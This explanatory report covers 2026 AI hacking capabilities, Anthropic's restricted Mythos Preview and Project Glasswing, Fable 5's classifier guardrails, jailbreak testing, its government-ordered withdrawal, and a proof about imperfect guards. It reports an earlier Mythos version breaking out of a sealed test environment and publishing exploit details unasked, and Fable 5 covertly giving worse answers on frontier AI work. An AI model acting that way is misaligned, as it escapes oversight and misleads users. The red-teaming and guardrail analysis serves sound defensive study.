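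NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said AI was also helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

### Why stronger models are different

The NCSC's reassurance in November applies to attacks on known weaknesses, because organisations can't install an update for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Even after the developer has written a fix, users may have to wait for it, and this delay allowed GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on Firefox.

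A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published a much more urgent warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours. This warning is compatible with the earlier one because it describes what stronger models can do, rather than what attackers were already doing.

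If open models keep catching up, attackers will get similar abilities within months, so defenders need access to the stronger models first. A developer that keeps its weights private for now can still widen access later.

We can learn even less about biology from the evidence on hacking, because biology has no quick equivalent of a software update. Filtering training data also looks most useful in biology, because most users don't need detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. But researchers have tested filtering mainly on small models and substitute topics. Until they have better results from larger models, a developer shouldn't assume that filtering makes it safe to publish the weights of a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

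Keeping those weights private doesn't address Howard's worry, because the developer's leaders still have the full model. Forethought's remedy is to give several independent organisations access. This doesn't require publishing the weights, because the organisations could use the model on the developer's computers, but they would then depend on the developer for access.

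## Claude Mythos Preview, released only to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained, which it didn't plan to release to the public. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little or no human help. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access for defensive use under a programme named Project Glasswing. This put into practice the advice to give hacking capabilities to defenders first.

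### What the model could do

Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They tested the model by putting copies of it in sealed environments with a program's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. Each copy focused on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. It read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report with an attack that demonstrated any flaw it found. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and worth reporting.

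According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model to find a way to take over a remote computer and have a working attack the next morning.

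The model improved most at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. According to Anthropic's system card, the test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines an attack. These exploits therefore wouldn't have been enough to take over someone's computer. But in other work the model combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

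The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

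The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The result was still worrying for the many real organisations that aren't well defended.

### Why Anthropic withheld it

The system card says that Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the company to withhold the model, and that it did so largely because of the model's hacking ability. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and then link them into complete attacks.

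Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to find and fix flaws before they release their software. They compare AI to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. The danger is in the transition, while old software is still full of flaws that attackers can suddenly find easily.

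Guardrails weren't yet good enough for that transition, because a classifier strict enough to stop attackers would also have blocked many defenders. Anthropic planned to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and eventually offer everyone models as capable as Mythos Preview.

### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic chose the members and named eleven launch partners besides itself. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), and two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own code and open-source code that others depend on.

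Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million returned. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Members agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. All new members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access too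 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

The terms limited members to cybersecurity work. Classifiers flagged three kinds of request: those that are almost never harmless, such as writing a computer worm; risky ones with some legitimate uses, such as writing an exploit; and common ones that could still do harm, such as looking for flaws. The classifiers didn't block these requests, because that would have hindered the defenders. Members therefore had something like a broad domain exemption for hacking. Anthropic also had a helpful-only version, which it used to test the model's dangerous capabilities.

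Without blocking, this arrangement relies heavily on vetting users, which doesn't address what the model might do unasked. During a test, an earlier version followed an instruction to break out of a sealed computer and message a researcher. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic reports that all the severe incidents of this kind involved earlier versions, though some outside pilot users had access to those versions.

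### Flaws found and flaws fixed

After about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

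Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker pass off a fake bank website as genuine. The library's maintainers have since fixed it, but most of the other flaws remain unfixed. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from the copy of its public dashboard in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's latest version of the dashboard (2026), which includes flaws found by other Claude models.

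| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Flaws are being found faster than people can check and fix them. Outside security firms have to reproduce each flaw and write it up, and then the maintainers, often volunteers, have to repair it. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through the firms, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly. In May, some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

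Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. For open-source software, paying people to check and repair flaws might therefore have achieved more than giving another company a better model to find them.

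Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. Bruce Schneier complained in June that the data looked odd and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It does publish a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each listed flaw. Once it reveals a flaw, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the description hasn't changed.

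In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims nearly five months into the programme. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn findings, while the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, but anyone can repeat these counts. They suggest that Anthropic's early totals overstated how many serious flaws the model had found, though even half that number would be large.

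It's also unclear how much of the discovery was due to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Only one was a real security flaw, and it wasn't serious. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

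### How much time defenders gained

Exploit writing gives a better estimate of the head start because Epoch AI has test scores for it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. A model on trend would therefore have matched it around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend, and a rival that stayed that far ahead of it could have matched Mythos Preview by August or September. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

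A rival seems to have caught up by November. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. The gap is wide, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because each company now runs the test with different tasks.

Defenders therefore had a lead of perhaps four to seven months. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but not for open-source maintainers, who by early November had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Patches also protect only the people who install them. Still, if Anthropic had sold the model openly, attackers would have had it from April and defenders would have had no lead.

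### US agencies without instructions

The US government was slow to benefit from the model, although Anthropic had been discussing it with officials since before the launch. On 10 June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks. Another version of the story, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026), reports that the White House had stayed silent after a failed attempt to ban Anthropic's products.

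The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, had the most obvious need for the model. Officials were considering having it scan other agencies' systems with the model (Kelley, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). CISA got full access around 10 June, two months after the private partners, and a week later it still had no clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). The administration had also proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, according to the Stimson Center.

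A bank on Anthropic's list could start looking for flaws in April, while the agency responsible for government networks waited until June. The delay seems to have had more to do with politics than with Anthropic's selection rules, but it shows that an invited organisation benefits little if it can't get permission to accept.

### Should a company choose who is protected?

Anthropic decided which organisations could prepare for a threat that it expected to affect everyone. Its announcements describe no way for those it turned down to appeal. A country or company outside the programme had to hope that a participant would find and fix the flaws in the software it used. The Stimson Center thinks temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, but warns that other companies with worse intentions could use the precedent to control who gets access to AI.

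Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* also accepts that the cautious release was justified, but objects to Anthropic's belief that it should have the final say over how people use its AI. Stratechery argues that sincere concern about safety doesn't remove this problem, because people convinced of their own good intentions have often used them to justify harmful decisions.

The main reply is that defenders needed a head start. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that selling the model to the public would have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. The first partners were also a sensible choice if the aim was to protect as many people as possible quickly. When Microsoft or Apple repairs its software, hospitals and small businesses outside Glasswing can install the update. Those updates don't fix software written just for them or systems they have configured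 badly.

The need for a head start is a strong argument for restricting the model, but it doesn't settle who should choose the members. Anthropic could have published its criteria in advance and let an outside panel apply them, while still keeping the model from attackers. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. No such body existed then, and building one would have taken time, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to choose the first 50 members itself. That reason gets weaker with each expansion. By August the company was working out further additions with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This gave a second party some say, though the government has its own interests in who gets the technology.

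### Exclusive or shared access?

Glasswing looks like shared access if you count its users. About 50 organisations besides Anthropic could use the model in April and about 200 could by June, and government testers also had access. Many of these organisations, such as Apple and the Linux Foundation, are independent in that Anthropic can't give them orders. Amazon is less independent because it has invested in Anthropic.

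Having several partners use the model also made it harder for any one of them to hide a flaw and exploit it later. In the Firefox test, nearly every successful run used the same two flaws, even from different starting points. If copies of a model tend to find the same flaws, a second partner scanning the same open-source code would often find those that a dishonest partner had hidden.

Anthropic was the only party described as able to see how the others used the model. Its classifiers monitored the partners, who saw only the findings that other members chose to share. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself. There is no sign that it did, but outsiders couldn't find out from the public ledger, because they can't tell whether a flaw is missing from it. Anthropic could also cut off any partner, and no partner could stop Anthropic from using the model.

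Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but partners could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, including for AI research. The company therefore had the model almost to itself for strategy, research and other work outside security until June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Mythos Preview was better than rival models, but not by enough to make a coup plausible.

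Glasswing therefore gave defenders access to one capability, under Anthropic's control. It helped them protect themselves from attackers, but did little to help them check Anthropic. To get closer to what Forethought means by sharing, Anthropic could have let an outside body such as AISI see the records of how the partners and its own staff used the model.

### Who may use Mythos now

The current model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is still open only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's program for security teams, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three levels of access since 6 October, and Glasswing's members moved to one called Specialized Access. The price has fallen to less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost, so vetting now keeps out more defenders than cost does. Access has also been less reliable than members might have expected, since a US government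 order in June temporarily cut them off from Mythos 5, an earlier version.

Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some approved security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that agreement for now. This protects sensitive information about their systems but leaves fewer records to examine if one of them misuses the model.

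Many more organisations can use Mythos indirectly. Business customers can have Claude Security scan code they own and return a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the underlying model for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. This lets a hospital benefit from the model without anyone having to trust its staff with direct access. A list of flaws can still help an attacker who has obtained someone else's code, so the provider has to check that customers own what they scan.

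## Claude Fable 5, released to the public with guardrails and then withdrawn

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two forms: Claude Mythos 5 for the vetted partners in Project Glasswing, and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Both have the same weights, so only guardrails kept the public from using the model's most dangerous abilities. Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to switch both models off, and Fable was unavailable until 1 July.

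### What the guardrails blocked

In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88%. Claude Opus 4.8, previously the most capable Claude model available to the public, did so in 9%. The guardrails on Fable 5 were meant to limit the public to the lower success rate.

When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a classifier passed it to Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The same happened with suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason instead, unless they had set up a fallback model. An attacker who couldn't get past the classifiers therefore got no more hacking help from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8.

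The cybersecurity classifier worked in two stages. A simple detector called a probe screened all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. The probe sent anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two outputs together determined whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the language model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated systems, and gave most weight to long tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

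The biology block was much broader than on earlier models, which had refused only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic's strongest evidence for concern came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Three teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, which could also help someone design a weapon. Fable 5 therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones.

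### How well the guardrails held in tests

In a test where nobody tried to disguise the attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some of the work before anything stopped it.

Attackers who do try are harder to stop. To imitate them, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. Such testing is one reason companies keep helpful-only models. The attacker could break a task into small pieces and go back a step whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

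People also tried to jailbreak the model. Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unblocks most or all hacking tasks, from a narrow one, which unblocks only a particular task.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
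| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A Firefox exploit, but no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some steps of an attack |

The bounty results overstate how well the guardrails held, because participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and most of them weren't attacking Fable itself. The institute's result is more worrying. Its testers needed only hours to get answers about finding and exploiting flaws, and two more days to get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, though not reliably. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

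Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days against top experts working continuously, and said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It relied on noticing an attack in time, so it required business customers to let it keep their Fable traffic for 30 days.

### Harmless requests that the guardrails blocked

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through. It reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

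That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and most are probably mistaken. To use invented numbers, suppose that 40 of every 1,000 sessions trigger a classifier and that one of the 1,000 is a real attack. Even if the classifier catches the attack, it also interrupts 39 people who have done nothing wrong. A security engineer would also be blocked far more often than a novelist.

Anthropic measured how often Fable 5 refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and found rates of 0.01% through the API and 0.49% in its own app. But the test prompts covered the general topics in Anthropic's usage policy, such as violence and elections, so these rates don't measure how often Fable 5 refused requests for legitimate security work.

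### The safeguard users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that worked without notifying users. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the model gave deliberately worse answers when people asked for help building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic worried that this help would speed up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own and less well guarded.

AI researchers were shocked, and according to the Stimson Center they saw an attempt to hold back open-source research and mislead users. Corrections in Anthropic's system card show that the hidden safeguard concerned frontier AI development, although the Stimson Center describes it as a measure against distillation. On 11 June Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard so that requests concerning frontier AI development also went to an Opus model, with a notice.

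The complaint was justified. Users who see a block can object or try another model, but they can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and may build on it for weeks. A model that secretly does worse work for its developer's competitors also comes uncomfortably close to having a secret loyalty. Anthropic had described the safeguard in its system card, but few people read a document of more than 300 pages before using a model.

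### The order of 12 June

The next day, Amazon told senior White House officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. CyberScoop wrote that a second security researcher had reported a jailbreak. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department, which normally uses such orders to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers.

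The order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. That included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The order didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

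Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that if regulators applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a frontier model.

The security case for the order depends on the harm that a worse jailbreak could have allowed. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials were concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such models. An intelligence service has the staff and patience to turn a small weakness into a large one, and the UK institute's testers had made quick progress toward doing so. On 12 June nobody could be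 sure how far the new method would go. The shutdown was also reversible, unlike the harm from an attack on a hospital, because Anthropic could switch the models back on later.

Many security professionals thought the order did more harm than good. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they didn't involve mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. The order had taken Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to repair critical software.

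### How the models came back

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported this in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and partners abroad still could not use Mythos 5.

OpenAI announced the same day that it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A small group of vetted partners could use it, and OpenAI gave the government their details. Within three weeks of Fable 5's release, the government had influenced who could use the newest models from two of the leading companies, through an order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

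The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

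Fable 5 came back with stricter guardrails. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Moussouris objected to this in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, because defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging. Most of them, she wrote, will never qualify for Mythos and must use the weaker model that answers when Fable refuses. She compared the controls to US export rules of the 1990s, which treated strong encryption as a weapon. To comply, software makers shipped weak encryption, which criminals found easy to break. In her view, the danger is the software flaws themselves, which remain whether or not a guarded model is allowed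 to find them.

She is right that blocking a defender doesn't repair anything, and that attackers could carry on with other models. But her argument is stronger for ordinary flaws than for the hardest exploits. On the Chrome tasks, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the possible steps towards a full exploit, against 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An attacker who couldn't use Mythos 5 in June had no equally good substitute among those models. The guardrails were worth some inconvenience to prevent the hardest exploits, but much less for the everyday debugging that the new classifier interrupted.

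### Did the guardrails fail badly enough?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something that Anthropic's guardrails were meant to block. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Whether that justified withdrawing the model depends mainly on what the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

Fable 5 seems to have added almost nothing to what other models could do. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it worked with Amazon and the government on the review. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's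 AI testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong.

Officials didn't have all of this on the first day. Suspending a model makes sense as long as

q · L > C

where *q* is the chance that the jailbreak leads to serious attacks that wouldn't otherwise happen, *L* is the harm they would do, and *C* is the cost of keeping the model switched off. If *L* is a crippled power grid, even a small *q* can justify a few days. But *q* should fall as people test the jailbreak, while *C* grows with each day that defenders and businesses go without the model. Giving the same problems to eight other models shouldn't take long, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already confirmed that other models could do as much.

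A short suspension of Fable 5 was therefore defensible, but the published evidence doesn't justify 19 days. The government may have known things it couldn't publish. Even so, the order didn't fit the problem well. It applied only to foreigners, though an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. And Mythos 5's partners already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a way past Fable's guardrails was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. Officials may also have worried about partners abroad, since Anthropic had added organisations in more than 15 countries ten days earlier, but they needed to justify that concern separately.

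The UK institute's results were a better reason for caution than Amazon's report. Its testers had made rapid progress towards harmful, multi-step attacks on Fable's final safeguards, and Anthropic launched the model without waiting for them to finish. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, so the decision had worked out up to then. But it had exposed everyone whose software the model could attack to the risk that the safeguards would fail.

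### Why nobody can promise a perfect guardrail

A standard that allowed no jailbreaks would be impossible to meet in general, for both mathematical and practical reasons. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as a set *B* of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks everything in *B* and nothing else. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string of characters, a perfect guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given string belongs to *B*.

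If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard would be such an algorithm, because it would determine whether the policy forbids a given string.

A program can check text for banned phrases by searching for them, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmful. Given any program *M*, someone could write a second program that runs *M* in isolation and deletes a hospital's records if *M* finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when *M* finishes, so a perfect guard could determine whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

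For a policy like that, a guard that stops every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Better engineering can reduce this over-blocking but can't eliminate it without letting something harmful through.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof leaves a lot open. Real models limit the length of their answers, so the set of possible answers is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, although there is no general method for constructing one. The theorem also applies to strings regardless of how often a model produces them. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still make almost no mistakes in ordinary use, so the proof doesn't show that Fable 5's guardrails had to fail or were useless.

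A low average error doesn't protect against people who look for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss from each use is at least

α · σ · λ

where α is the chance that an attacker is the one using the model, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least harm such an output does. Suppose that one use in 100,000 is an attack and that 1% of attacks succeed. A billion uses would then include 10,000 attacks, of which 100 would succeed. The guard could have a superb record on the other uses and this number wouldn't change.

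Perfect enforcement is possible in some cases if the monitor controls actions instead of judging text. A monitor can stop an AI agent from ever connecting to a forbidden computer if it can detect and block every attempt. This would suit a company running agents on its own machines. It would help much less with a public chatbot, because the harm may come later, when someone copies an exploit from the answer and runs it elsewhere.

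Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy specify which errors it tolerates, how often, and against what kind of attacker. For Fable 5, a regulator might have required that experts who attacked the model for a week get no more help from it than other public models offer. Fable 5 would probably have met that standard despite Amazon's jailbreak, but might not have if the UK institute's testers had made theirs reliable.

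### Who should be able to withdraw a model?

A company loses money and customers when it withdraws its own model, so it shouldn't be the only one able to withdraw it. Anthropic agrees, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It argued that the June order met none of those conditions.

The Stimson Center worries that governments can use such powers to discipline companies as well as to protect the public. The order followed an open clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military use of Claude, which made political motives easy to suspect. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were not singling Anthropic out. But without published reasons, the order is hard to defend against that suspicion, even if the suspicion is unfounded. Paubox quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick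 as writing afterwards that his department and Anthropic had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company that needs officials' approval has a reason to avoid offending them on other matters.

Amazon was also in an awkward position, because it had invested in Anthropic and was one of its Glasswing partners but develops its own AI models. A responsible partner should report a flaw whatever its other interests, but those interests are a reason for a neutral technical body to check the report before anyone acts on it.

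Foreign users had the least say in the decision. A hospital in Canada or a bank in Japan lost access overnight because of a government it couldn't vote out or easily challenge. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by choosing Chinese AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation and advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off all its users, but they would also make it much easier for a government to exclude only foreigners.

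The order also concentrated access. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully use both models throughout. From 26 June, the government agencies and large companies on the approved list could use them too, while the public and foreign partners had to wait. This arrangement lasted only a few days, and nobody could have staged a coup with these models. But with a much stronger model, a power meant to prevent misuse could leave a government and the companies it chooses as the only users.

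A better procedure would let officials suspend a model for a few days in an emergency but require them to give the company written technical reasons. A body such as CAISI would test the jailbreak and compare the results with what other available models can do. The order would lapse unless a court or another independent body renewed it, and judges could examine secret evidence in private. Vetted defenders would keep their access unless the problem concerned them. The government could still have acted on 12 June under this procedure, but it would have needed agreement from someone outside the executive to keep the models off for the rest of the month.

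Officials and companies would also need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. This would have helped in June, since Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure. But a jailbreak could also score lower on that measure just because several other companies had released equally dangerous models, so regulators should also consider the total harm attackers can do.

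### How Anthropic offers Fable now

Anthropic has kept Fable and Mythos separate, but in Fable 5.1 it relaxed the block on searching source code for vulnerabilities, one of the restrictions that had annoyed defenders.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use it, and it costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5 did at launch. It still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

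## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon. They disagreed over whether a company that sells AI to the armed forces may restrict how they use it. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused any limits beyond those already in law. When Anthropic kept insisting on the assurances, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems.

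### How a negotiation became a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes most of this history, which comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

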